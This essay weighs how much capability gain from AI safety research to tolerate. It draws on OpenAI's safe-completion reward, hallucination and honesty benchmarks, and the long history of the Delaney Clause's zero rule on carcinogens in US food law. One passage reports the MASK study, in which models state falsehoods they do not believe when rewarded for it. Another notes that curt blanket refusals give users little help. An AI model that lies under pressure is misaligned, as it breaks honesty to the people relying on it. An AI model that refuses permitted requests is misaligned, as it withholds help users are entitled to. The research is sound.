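# Setting a tolerable threshold for capability advances produced by safety research

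## What capability spillover is and why a limit on it is hard to set

Capability spillover is the advance in AI systems' general abilities that comes from research meant to make those systems safer. Some authors call it a capabilities externality, after the economic term for a side effect that falls on outsiders. A spillover threshold is the amount above which somebody must change, review, withhold or stop a project. Researchers face the question of how much spillover to tolerate when they choose what to work on, as do funders, laboratories and governments when they decide what to support, publish or release.

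OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supplied a fairly clean case in August 2025. Its earlier chat models had learned to treat each request as either harmless or harmful, and so to answer in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, described a replacement that grades the answer instead of the request. It works mainly in the reinforcement learning stage, where a model tries out answers and a score pushes it towards the better ones. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

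r = h × s

An answer that seriously breaks the safety policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but gets little reward, because *h* is low. The most useful answer the policy allows gets the highest reward. On a borderline question, that often means general information without the operational detail.

To see what the change did, the team trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. Between three and five people compared the two versions' answers to each of 2,000 ChatGPT prompts on illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% of the old one's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, with the rest tied. The new safety method had therefore produced a small gain in safety and a large one in helpfulness. OpenAI's released models showed a similar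 helpfulness gap, with GPT-5 beating the older o3 by 56% to 32%, but the controlled pair is better evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training.

Whether that counts as spillover depends on definitions. Here, safety research means research whose stated aim is to reduce harm from AI systems, whatever else it produces. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends nearly the same account, which includes work on bias and privacy as well as work on catastrophes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", though the word "merely" allows for work that does both.

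General capabilities are abilities that help an AI system across most tasks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) names accuracy, reasoning and sequential decision-making on typical problems. A fuller list would add prediction, classification, planning, data compression, efficient learning, the ability to do research, helpfulness, informativeness and carrying out clear instructions, but not skill in one specialised application, such as climate modelling. OpenAI's result is spillover under the fuller list, but it is unclear whether it is under the shorter one. The reviewers saw only prompts about illicit behaviour, so their votes don't show whether the model got better at tasks such as algebra.

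Researchers usually try to settle such questions with a benchmark, a standardised test with fixed tasks and a scoring rule, so that they can compare models. Casper and colleagues note that developers game benchmarks, that models come to saturate them, and that scores often fail to predict how reliably a system does real work. A benchmark may therefore show no spillover even when some has occurred.

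### Why some people count it as a harm

The worry is that more capable systems will arrive before people can handle them safely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with two quantities. The capability frontier is how able the most advanced systems are, and the safety range is how able a system can be while people can still handle it safely. Trouble starts when the frontier moves beyond the range. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at any given level, or use them for safety work, before stronger ones replace them. The paper is about rivalry between states and companies, where a doubling of speed is at least imaginable. A single safety project would have a tiny fraction of that effect, but the mechanism is the same, and the effects of many projects could add up.

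The online essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that a researcher benefits immediately from a more capable model, while the harm lies in the future and is easy to miss. It concludes that anyone who advances capabilities for the sake of alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) needs overwhelmingly convincing arguments, and that people should be more suspicious than they usually are of the claim that "it would have happened soon anyway." That seems right as a warning against self-serving excuses, but it is less convincing as a general presumption, because the claim is sometimes true.

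Safety research can also speed up progress through the market, without improving any benchmark score. Casper and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They write that progress in these areas is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may slow capability development, since developers cannot make good use of uncontrollable systems for automated research. If so, solving those problems would speed it up. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention the objection that safety work may create a false sense of security and so lead to earlier deployment.

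It is hard to decide whether a threshold should count these indirect effects. A rule that counted them in full would most restrict the safety methods that work best. That is a good reason to keep them separate from direct gains in ability, even if the indirect effects turn out to be larger.

### The case that spillover helps

Many people who work on safety are much less worried about spillover, and some welcome it. A more capable model may foresee the consequences of its actions and avoid failures that a weaker one would not. Hendrycks and Mazeika grant this, even though they want safety researchers to avoid raising capabilities. They point out that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, makes models both more accurate and more robust to unusual inputs.

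Usefulness also affects whether developers adopt a safety method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) discusses the "safety tax", the capability lost and extra engineering required when using a safety method, and observes that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax. Spillover is a negative safety tax, because the method adds capability instead of reducing it. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, another online essay, looks for techniques that advance alignment and capabilities together. Developers would adopt such techniques without a regulator requiring it. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that the effect on general capabilities is not a very large worry anyway, because AI companies are already trying so hard to raise them.

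More capable models are not always safer. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) compared its own safety training with two strong reasoning models, Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Both did well on standard reasoning benchmarks but significantly worse on safety tasks. This is enough to show that reasoning ability is no substitute for safety training, though two models from one family cannot show that reasoning is bad for safety. Capability can still sometimes help safety, so not every unit of spillover can be treated as a unit of harm.

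### Why the researchers' aim does not settle the matter

A limit on capability advances has to cover safety researchers as well as people who set out to build more powerful systems, because work toward a safety goal can also advance capabilities. Truthfulness is an example. It sounds like a pure safety goal, but Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy means having correct beliefs about the world, which is plainly a general capability. Calibration means holding those beliefs with the right degree of confidence, and honesty means reporting them as they are; both are safety goals. A team could make a model more truthful by teaching it more facts and better reasoning, but this would be ordinary capabilities research even if the team called it safety research.

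The parts come apart when people measure them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on a test of factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers because it almost always guesses. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this difference with a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of partially or not at all. By that formula, the two OpenAI models have rates of about 33% and 99%. Among current models, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the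 lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The rate is useful here because it measures restraint rather than knowledge, so a model that declined every question would get the best possible score of zero. OpenAI also says that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

Honesty needs a different test, since a model can represent the truth and still state a falsehood. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first put models in situations that rewarded a false statement. They then asked the same models about the same facts in neutral terms, treated those answers as the models' beliefs, and counted a lie whenever the earlier statement contradicted a belief. Across 27 models, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, where 1 would mean an identical ordering,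 and −0.60 with honesty. A truthfulness score that mostly tracks accuracy, as they say most such scores do, can therefore rise while honesty falls. The negative correlation doesn't prove that scale makes models lie, because Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty largely to design and fine-tuning decisions.

Some projects can target safer improvements. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to find claims the model was unsure of, and trained it to correct them. When run with the detection system, the model was 58% less likely to hallucinate, and its scores on standard benchmarks held steady. Other projects are harder to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, can be both an alignment method and a capabilities method, since people tend to prefer the answers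 of smarter models.

Capability spillover can be a concern even for research that builds nothing. In *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, one respondent feared that work on forecasting new capabilities would also enable dual-use advances, which have both harmful and legitimate applications, and so cancel the safety benefit. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that whether any technical field, including safety, helps humanity depends on where its ideas end up and how people apply them.

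### What a threshold has to settle

If judging research by its aims doesn't work, the obvious alternative is to judge it by its results. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers report how a method affects both a safety measure and general capabilities, and show that it improves the balance between them. The proposal rests on the idea of differential progress, which is improvement in safety beyond what the general rise in capabilities would have brought. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to flag inputs unlike anything in a model's training. Image classifiers tend to get better at it as they get more accurate, so a method that only raises accuracy brings no differential progress, even though the safety score goes up.

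Differential progress and spillover are separate quantities, and a method can produce a lot of both. Suppose every 10-point gain on a capability benchmark normally brings 5 points on a safety benchmark, and a new method adds 10 points of capability and 8 of safety. The method has produced 3 points of differential progress and 10 points of spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count the differential progress as an achievement. They also advise more cautious researchers to keep spillover minimal, but give no figure for "minimal".

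Thresholds are already familiar in AI policy, but mostly of another sort. The risk thresholds that Casper and colleagues discuss concern how dangerous a system is, for instance whether it could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack. A spillover threshold concerns how much a piece of research adds to what systems can do, and it needs several decisions that depend on one another. Imagine a funder who had to rule on OpenAI's safe-completion training:

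- **Kind of rule.** A zero rule would forbid the work once anyone found a capability gain, while a rule that weighed benefits against costs might welcome it.
- **Test.** Human votes on helpfulness showed a large effect, and a mathematics benchmark might have shown none.
- **Unit.** Nobody can add a 53-to-30 win rate to another project's three extra points on a coding test. Both might convert into computing power saved, or into days by which a more dangerous system arrives sooner.
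- **Number.** The funder has to say how much is too much, for one project and perhaps for everything it pays for in a year.
- **Enforcer.** A funder can attach conditions to a grant, but it may never see what a laboratory does with the method afterwards.

A strict limit on capability gains does little if the test is too crude to detect a breach, while a rule allowing no gains could stop nearly all safety research if the test is sensitive.

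### What food law can and cannot teach

Lawyers have long called effects too small to bother with *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Under this principle, a rule need not apply to such effects, even where its wording seems to cover them.

American food law illustrates that principle. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned cancer-causing additives outright, and regulators then spent decades arguing over risks too small to matter. They had to decide what counted as finding that an additive caused cancer, how to turn a test result into a risk to people, and which risks they could ignore. Anyone who wants to limit capability spillover has to make the same kinds of decisions.

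The comparison with food regulation is weak mainly because safety research has a safety benefit of its own, so banning a project with some spillover may leave people in more danger than the project would have. Banning a food dye sacrifices some colour and perhaps some money, but it can only lower the risk of cancer, unless the replacement is worse. Food regulators can also take a product off the shelves, which is not possible with a published method.

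Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, have no acceptable level, because people cannot tolerate such a failure even once. This premise counts against stopping a safety project that would reduce an existential risk by more than its spillover adds, even though on its own it seems to support a limit of zero spillover with no *de minimis* exception.

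## What happened when American law allowed no carcinogenic additives

The Delaney Clause is a zero rule, one that forbids any amount of an unwanted effect once somebody has found it. Congress put it into food law three times, for food additives in 1958, colour additives in 1960 and animal drugs in 1968. It is a good test of such rules because the wording for food and colours hardly changed for decades. Meanwhile, chemists got far better at finding carcinogens, and many of the officials in charge of the rule stopped believing in it.

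### The rule and the argument for it

Under the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, a company had to show that an additive was safe before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve it. "Safe" meant a reasonable certainty of no harm, which left officials some discretion. Representative James Delaney of New York wanted to remove that discretion for carcinogens. A 1955 ruling had allowed up to one part per million of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, on crops. *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988) quotes Delaney telling a House hearing that the ruling had opened a door to carcinogens in food, and that the door "should be slammed shut and locked".

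The FDA's parent department, Health, Education, and Welfare, at first saw no reason to single out cancer. It also feared that a loosely worded ban would cover sugar and olive oil, because injecting either into laboratory animals could cause tumours. It dropped its objection after redrafting the clause to fix this. The version Congress passed bars the FDA from treating an additive as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" when people or animals swallow it, or if it is found to do so in other tests that are "appropriate for the evaluation of the safety of food additives".

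The 1960 clause has one part for colours that people swallow and another for colours they don't, such as those in face powder. Under both parts, a colour "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed" (listing means approval) if the department's Secretary finds that it causes cancer in people or animals.

By then the department had changed sides and was asking for the clause. Its Secretary, Arthur Flemming, told Congress that "no one can tell us with any assurance at all" how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. An official with the power to allow small doses would therefore have nothing to base the decision on. Scientists would still judge whether a test was sound and whether it really showed cancer, and one unexplained tumour in one rat would not be enough. But Flemming said that "once this decision is made, the limits of judgment have been reached".

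Flemming added that people were already exposed to carcinogens they could not avoid, which made it more important not to add others on purpose. He also promised that if scientists ever learned to set a safe dose, the department would return to Congress to ask for the authority to use it.

Flemming claimed only that nobody knew which doses were safe, not that every dose was dangerous. Nobody knows how much capability spillover is safe today, either. But not knowing the safe amount justifies a ban only if the ban gives up little of value, as was the case for the dyes Congress was considering in 1960.

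In 1958 a Senate committee wrote that the bill "reads and means the same with or without" the clause. Merrill finds this hard to believe, because the clause prescribed a conclusion where the general standard required the FDA to use its judgement.

### Better chemistry made the rule stricter

Supporters of the clause expected it to affect few substances. In 1957 W. C. Hueper, a scientist at the National Cancer Institute, could name only four direct food additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminant as likely targets.

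Then measurement improved. Until 1955, according to Merrill, chemists usually recorded any pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. When FDA researchers analysed 120 foods between 1980 and 1982, they found residues of 60 chemicals, including 39 below that limit, which chemists using the 1955 methods would probably have missed.

Toxicologists were also finding more carcinogens. The biochemist Bruce Ames reported that the National Cancer Institute had tested about 200 chemicals in eight years and judged 60% of them carcinogenic, though the testers may have picked the more suspicious ones. Many carcinogens turned out to occur naturally, in mouldy peanuts for instance, or to form when people grilled meat. Richard Doll and Richard Peto, who studied the causes of cancer, attributed nearly a third of cases to diet but no more than 1% to chemical additives, including pesticides. So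 the clause applied to more and more substances as experts came to think that additives mattered less.

A zero rule therefore has a threshold in practice, which is the detection limit of whatever test people are using. That threshold can fall a thousandfold without anyone deciding to lower it. A ban on capability spillover would have the same weakness. A gain of one percentage point would disappear in the noise of a 200-question benchmark but might show up on one with 20,000 questions, so a laboratory could go from obeying the rule to breaking it just by using a better test.

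### How officials got round the ban

By 1988 the FDA had relied on the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food. This was partly because companies rarely asked the agency to approve a known carcinogen. But officials had also become good at arguing that the clause did not cover a particular substance.

In 1973, for example, the FDA decided to let farmers add selenium, an essential nutrient, to animal feed. Selenium had caused liver tumours in laboratory animals, but only at doses high enough to damage the liver first. The FDA reasoned that the clause did not cover a substance that caused cancer only in this indirect way, so long as the dose stayed below the harmful level. The agency had never before knowingly approved adding an animal carcinogen to food, and nobody filed a formal objection.

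The FDA found a broader way around the clause by separating an additive from its impurities. The dye Green No. 6 contained traces of p-toluidine, which causes cancer in animals. An older laboratory method had missed the impurity, but chemists confirmed its presence in 1982 with a more sensitive one. Under its earlier policy, the FDA would have refused the dye, even though the dye as a whole had not caused cancer. It now decided that the clause applied only to the additive, and that an unavoidable impurity with no function was only a "constituent". It estimated the cancer risk from the impurity at between one in 15 million and one in 150 million, and approved the dye. Glenn Scott sued over a related dye, Green No. 5, and a federal appeals court sided with the FDA.

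The impurities doctrine fits the wording of the clause well enough, but not Flemming's reason for it. If nobody knows a safe dose of p-toluidine, the person swallowing it faces the same risk whether or not the manufacturer wanted it there. A zero rule for safety research would invite a similar distinction, because a team could describe whatever part of its work had raised capabilities as incidental engineering, separate from the safety method under review.

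Nitrite is probably food law's closest parallel to the problem of safety research, because it prevents one danger while perhaps adding to another. Meat producers use it to prevent botulism, an often deadly form of food poisoning. In the late 1970s, after a laboratory experiment raised the possibility that nitrite caused cancer, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture thought that its benefits probably outweighed the risk. They asked the Attorney General whether they could phase it out slowly if the finding held up. The Attorney General replied in 1979 that they could not, because once they had found it carcinogenic, only Congress could allow its use to continue. The next year the Department of Agriculture found evidence that the government had approved nitrite in poultry before the 1958 law, as it had in meat. Substances with such an approval did not count as "food additives", so the clause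 did not apply. The result was sensible, but it depended on the earlier approval rather than on nitrite's value in preventing botulism.

Delay also kept colours on the market. The 1960 law let companies go on selling existing colours for two and a half years on a provisional list while they finished testing, and it let the Secretary extend that period. The FDA put off any systematic review for nearly fifteen years, then asked for new tests in 1977 because standards had risen. Three colours still had only provisional approval for some uses in 1987.

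None of these devices could be used for saccharin, an artificial sweetener in use since the early 1900s. A Canadian government study found malignant tumours in male rats, and the cause seemed to be saccharin itself, not an impurity. In April 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of saccharin for all foods. Consumers, makers of diet products and doctors who treated diabetic children protested, and that year Congress passed a law temporarily blocking the ban. By 1988 it had renewed the block four times. Merrill, who was the FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977 and took part in some of the agency's decisions in this period, concluded that "some ingredients are too important to ban" and that Congress would rather make exceptions one at a time than amend the clause itself.

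### Public Citizen v. Young

In the mid-1980s the FDA stopped looking for indirect ways around the ban and claimed the power to ignore small risks outright. The test case was two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. The agency accepted that both had caused cancer in laboratory animals, and it defended the tests against industry objections. A panel of government scientists then estimated the danger to people. Such an estimate combines evidence that a substance causes harm, a curve relating harm to dose, and a figure for how much of it people take in. The panel put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19.

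The FDA approved both dyes in August 1986. It argued that the *de minimis* principle allowed it to ignore any lifetime risk below one in a million. It had already used that cut-off for animal drugs, where Congress had written a limited exception into the clause. The consumer group Public Citizen sued.

In *Public Citizen v. Young*, Williams (1987), writing for a federal appeals court, took the estimates as accurate and agreed that the risks were trivial. He used some comparisons from the cosmetics industry. Eating one peanut every 250 days, with as much aflatoxin (a carcinogen from mould) as the FDA permitted, would carry a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. So would spending about 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington, because Denver's higher altitude exposes people to more cosmic radiation. The lifetime risk was one in 9 million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for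 Orange No. 17. A person would need exposure to more than 40 million chemicals as weak as Orange No. 17 to run even a hundredth of the average male smoker's risk.

The court nevertheless ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". American judges will usually read an exception for trivial cases into a statute unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", and Williams concluded that it had been. The provision next to the clause requires the FDA to weigh exposure, cumulative effects and other factors for every hazard except cancer. For cancer, the FDA may consider only whether the substance causes it. The House committee had also considered letting the Secretary permit a minute amount of a carcinogen if scientists thought it probably harmless, but rejected the idea because it would weaken the clause.

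The FDA replied that Congress had refused to let it declare a safe dose, and that ignoring a tiny risk was different. Williams agreed that the two differ but thought the difference weakened the agency's position. If Congress would not accept a dose that might carry no risk at all, he reasoned, it could hardly have meant to accept one with a small but real risk.

The government also argued that the dyes did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, because the risk at realistic doses was negligible. The Justice Department had reportedly pressed this argument on the FDA while the case was under way. Williams treated it as the old question "in a new guise". The FDA could use the best animal tests available, but it could not conclude from a small risk in people that the rats had not got cancer. Congress had meant the ban to follow automatically "once the FDA squeezed the scientific trigger".

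Industry lawyers also argued that scientific advances had made the clause outdated. They counted four known human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, along with more than 500 in animals, including ordinary substances such as vitamins C and D. Williams pointed out that Congress had heard about carcinogens in common foods before it voted, and had expected the department to return to Congress if the science changed. He wrote that this moment "may well have arrived," but that the court could not provide "the desired escape."

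Williams did think Congress had made an intelligible choice. Legislators were deeply alarmed about cancer, which was killing about 250,000 Americans a year. They thought colours were worth very little, and Delaney said they had no value "except so-called eye appeal". Congress could also amend the law if the ban turned out badly. The low value of colours probably mattered most. When the FDA tried to ban a carcinogen that many people wanted, Congress blocked the ban within the year.

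Williams also warned in the opinion that the ban could make people less safe. The law tolerates small risks from poisons that do not cause cancer. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of one in 20 million may therefore switch to a toxic one that does not cause cancer but has a risk of one in 10 million, doubling the danger to its customers. These figures are illustrative. Williams found no sign that anyone had pointed out the problem to Congress.

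Substitution could be worse in safety research, where the restricted method is itself a protection. Suppose a laboratory has two ways to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks. One blocks 95% of attempts and raises the model's score on a reasoning test by a tenth of a point. The other blocks 70% and doesn't change the score. A rule that allowed no capability gains would make the laboratory use the less effective method.

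### Pesticides and the 1996 Act

Williams had ruled only on colours and left the food clause undecided. A court took up that clause in 1992 in *Les v. Reilly*, a case about pesticides.

A pesticide residue on a raw crop did not count as a food additive, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could permit even a carcinogenic one up to a set limit. Turner (1998) explains in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* that the same limit carried over to processed food. If the limit on raw tomatoes was 2 parts per million, for example, tomato paste with 2 parts per million was legal. But if boiling down the tomatoes raised the concentration to 3, the residue became a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. A potent carcinogen could therefore be legal while a weak one was not, depending on whether processing raised the concentration above the limit.

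The EPA tried to allow four pesticides above the raw-food limit because they posed only a *de minimis* cancer risk. Shaheen's *Red Flags for Red 3* recounts that a second appeals court refused. The judges found the law's language "clear and mandatory" and held that the EPA had no discretion once a substance was found to cause cancer.

Congress dealt with the problem in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which passed the House by 417 votes to 0. The Act removed all pesticide residues from the definition of "food additive", so the clause no longer applied to them. In exchange, it set a stricter safety standard for residues on both raw and processed food, with an extra tenfold margin for infants and children. A committee explained in its report that the standard meant a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million.

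Turner, a lawyer who supports the Delaney Clause, shows that its versions for food additives, colours and animal drugs all survived, although newspapers announced its death. Congress had replaced a zero limit that covered a few pesticide residues with a small nonzero limit that covered all of them. Consumer and environmental groups split over the change. Opponents said that 35 pesticides about to be banned would now stay in use, while supporters expected the new standard to rule out any that were dangerous. Writing less than two years later, Turner could only call the fate of those 35 pesticides a major test of the new law.

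### Red No. 3

The clause came back into the news because of Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured dye that manufacturers put in sweets, icing and medicines. In studies published in 1987, male rats developed significantly more thyroid tumours when the dye made up 4% of their diet, but not when it made up 1% or less. In 1990 the FDA stopped allowing the dye in cosmetics but still allowed it in food.

Red Dye No. 3 stayed in food and swallowed medicines for another 35 years. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned for a full ban in 2022, citing the Delaney Clause, and California passed its own ban in 2023. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval for both uses and gave food makers until January 2027 to stop using the dye. The agency did not claim that the dye endangered anyone. Samuels notes in *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause* that the FDA called the ban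 a matter of law, because the process that gives rats tumours does not occur in people. This seems similar to the argument that had worked for selenium half a century earlier, but this time the FDA treated the finding in rats as enough to require a ban.

Samuels thinks Congress should change the law so that the FDA can consider realistic doses. Shaheen, writing in spring 2026, expected food companies to challenge the order in court and to ask again for an exception for small risks. Federal judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now have to interpret the clause themselves, but Shaheen still thinks they would probably uphold the order. The earlier cases support that view, because the judges in *Public Citizen* and *Les* found the words plain and rejected the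 agencies' readings.

### The case for and against a zero rule

The courts enforced the clause even when officials tried to relax it, which was what its supporters most wanted. The FDA, the EPA and the cosmetics industry all argued in court for an exception for small risks and lost, so any exception needed a vote in Congress. A 1996 bill to replace the remaining zero rules with a "negligible or insignificant risk" standard never reached a committee vote. Turner regards the need for Congress's approval as half the point of the clause, since the clause determines who sets the limit as well as what the limit is. The clause is also easy to campaign for. One group that opposed the 1996 Act said that "No Cancer" would always be a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer".

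The rule is simple to apply once the FDA has found that an additive causes cancer. In 2025 the agency did not need to work out how much Red No. 3 people ate or what it did to them. But reaching that finding takes a lot of judgement. Toxicologists have to examine tissue from hundreds of animals and decide which growths are tumours. The FDA then has to decide whether benign tumours count, and whether a result in one sex of one species is enough. Some observers said the FDA was slow to call anything a carcinogen, and Merrill suspected that it was slower with familiar ingredients than with new ones. A rule that allowed no capability spillover would likewise replace arguments about how much is too much with arguments about which benchmarks count and whether a gain is real.

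The strongest evidence against the clause is how little its results had to do with the size of the risk:

| Substance | Estimated cancer risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Saccharin | 1 to 4 in 10,000 | Congress kept it on sale |
| One peanut every 250 days, at the aflatoxin limit | 1 in 1 million | Legal |
| Red No. 19 | 1 in 9 million | Court overturned its approval |
| Green No. 6, from its impurity | 1 in 15 million to 1 in 150 million | FDA approved it |
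| Orange No. 17 | 1 in 19 billion | Court overturned its approval |

These estimates are rough, and Merrill gives both figures for saccharin. Even so, the sweetener that stayed on sale was more than a million times as risky as the dye that lost its approval. Substances stayed on sale because they had many users, a convenient chemical description or an approval from before 1958. This favoured old products over new ones, although newer technologies are often safer.

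Slow testing hurt companies with new additives, which they could not sell until the FDA approved them, but helped companies with old colours on the provisional list, which they could keep selling in the meantime. A zero rule for spillover would likewise give the people running a project a good reason not to look for capability gains if the project could continue until somebody found one.

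## How regulators decided which risks were too small to regulate

The DES proviso, an early exception to the Delaney Clause, concerned diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers gave to cattle and sheep to make them grow faster. DES causes cancer, so the clause would ordinarily have kept new uses of it off the market. But a properly treated animal clears the drug quickly, and its meat may contain no detectable residue. In 1962 Congress therefore allowed carcinogens in animal feed, provided that the additive did not harm the animals and a government-approved test found "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs. Over time, "no residue" came to mean residue below a numerical limit.

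### A residue nobody could find

Arthur Flemming's department had drafted the proviso in 1960, the year he told Congress that nobody could name a safe dose of a carcinogen. He saw no conflict between the two, because a drug that left no residue in food could not hurt the people who ate the food.

Representative Leonor Sullivan thought the exception would let carcinogens through. She reminded the House that officials had considered the drug given to chickens safe, but the government then found residues in the chickens' skin and spent $10 million removing them from the market. Better tests often revealed such residues, she said, "but by then the damage is done". The House rejected her amendment to delete the exception. Manufacturers feared instead that officials would keep looking for more sensitive tests and use them to cancel old approvals. Flemming promised to change a test only when new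 science clearly showed the need.

Sullivan and the manufacturers both assumed that some residue would remain, in amounts too small for the approved test to detect. "No residue" would then mean "less than this test can find", so the limit would depend on the test.

Tests for DES became much more sensitive. Early ones looked for the hormone's effect on the uteruses of mice. Merrill cites a food industry paper that put the detection limit at 100 parts per billion in 1958 and at one part per billion, or even parts per trillion, by 1979. Evidence against the drug grew over roughly the same period. In 1979 the FDA withdrew its approval of DES, concluding that low levels would appear in the edible tissues of cattle even when farmers followed the approved instructions (Federal Register, 1979). Some steers still had part of an implant in them after 120 days.

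### Where one in a million came from

The FDA had to decide how sensitive a test for residues needed to be. For a time it generally required the best test available, but this meant the legal limit would fall with each more sensitive instrument. Its alternative was to choose a cancer risk too small to matter, calculate the amount of residue that would produce that risk, and require a test that could detect that amount.

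In 1973 the FDA proposed a lifetime risk of one in 100 million, then switched to one in a million in 1977, according to *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* (2026), a set of research notes that quotes the official notices. The FDA took the first figure from a 1961 paper by Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan and called it "arbitrary but conservative".

Two years later the FDA explained why it had settled on a cancer risk of one in a million. Many people had complained that one in 100 million was needlessly strict, and the agency had come to agree that it blocked useful drugs without doing much for public health. It wanted a limit that would not significantly increase cancer but was otherwise "as high as possible", because Congress had meant some carcinogenic drugs to be available. Outside suggestions ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The FDA admitted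 that the choice between one in 10,000 and one in a million was hard, and said it had taken the more cautious figure.

Kelly (1991) later asked agencies that used the one-in-a-million standard where it came from. None could produce any documentation, and Kelly concluded that the figure was completely arbitrary and that the FDA had adopted it as "essentially zero". That is too harsh, because the FDA did give reasons for wanting a number in a certain range, although those reasons don't favour one in a million over, say, one in 300,000.

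The FDA also compared its figure, a lifetime risk of cancer, with the annual risk of dying in a motor accident, about one in 4,000. Over 70 years, the accident risk comes to about one in 57, so the comparison understated how small the cancer risk was.

A risk figure limits nothing until somebody converts it into a dose. Toxicologists give animals large doses, because a test on a few hundred rats could never reveal a risk of one in a million, and then use a mathematical curve to estimate what happens at small ones. Mantel and Bryan assumed that animals differ in how much of a carcinogen they can tolerate, and that the logarithm of this tolerance follows a bell curve:

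P(d) = Φ(a + log₁₀ d)

Here P is the probability of a tumour at dose d, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a is a constant fitted to the animal results. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a test dose might give tumours to as many as 1% of animals. To get the risk down to a target level, the formula requires dividing the dose by the amounts in the middle column. The last column uses a simpler assumption, that risk is proportional to dose:

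| Target risk | Mantel–Bryan curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | about 270 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 1,900 | 1,000,000 |

On the Mantel–Bryan curve, making the risk target a hundred times looser raised the permitted dose only about sevenfold. The choice of curve mattered more. A target of one in a million on a straight line permits a lower dose than one in 100 million on the Mantel–Bryan curve, and animal tests seldom show which curve is right at such low doses. People arguing about a threshold for capability spillover could easily have the same trouble if they agreed on how much harm is acceptable but not on how much harm a given advance does.

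### When a detectable residue counted as none

In December 1987, about ten weeks after losing *Public Citizen v. Young*, the FDA issued a final rule that used one in a million to define "no residue" as well as to determine how good a test had to be. The agency explained that it could never be sure every trace of a drug had gone, so it would treat food as having no residue whenever the amount posed an insignificant risk. The FDA could therefore record a piece of liver as having no residue even if an approved test found a carcinogen in it.

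The FDA and the EPA asked the Justice Department whether this was legal. The answer came in October 1995, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995). This office advises the rest of the federal government on the law. It reached three conclusions:

- The FDA could reject a test that was too crude to find residues at the one-in-a-million level.
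- It did not have to replace an approved test when a more sensitive one came along.
- It could not call a residue "no residue" once an approved test had found it, however small the risk.

The first conclusion seems to conflict with *Public Citizen*, in which the court refused to let the FDA consider how small a risk was. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that the FDA had wanted to use the risk estimate in that case to avoid the ban. By contrast, if the FDA rejects a weak test, the exception is unavailable and the ban applies.

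A decent argument against the third conclusion is that nobody can show that every molecule is gone, so a literal "no residue" would make the proviso useless, and Congress can't have meant that. The office answered that Congress had asked for something achievable, which was for an approved test to find no residue. Some residue could still be present when a test finds none.

The lawyers acknowledged that their distinction might make no practical difference. If the FDA approved a test that could detect residues down to the one-in-a-million level and no further, the same meat would pass under either reading. But they thought the FDA still had to follow the procedure Congress had written.

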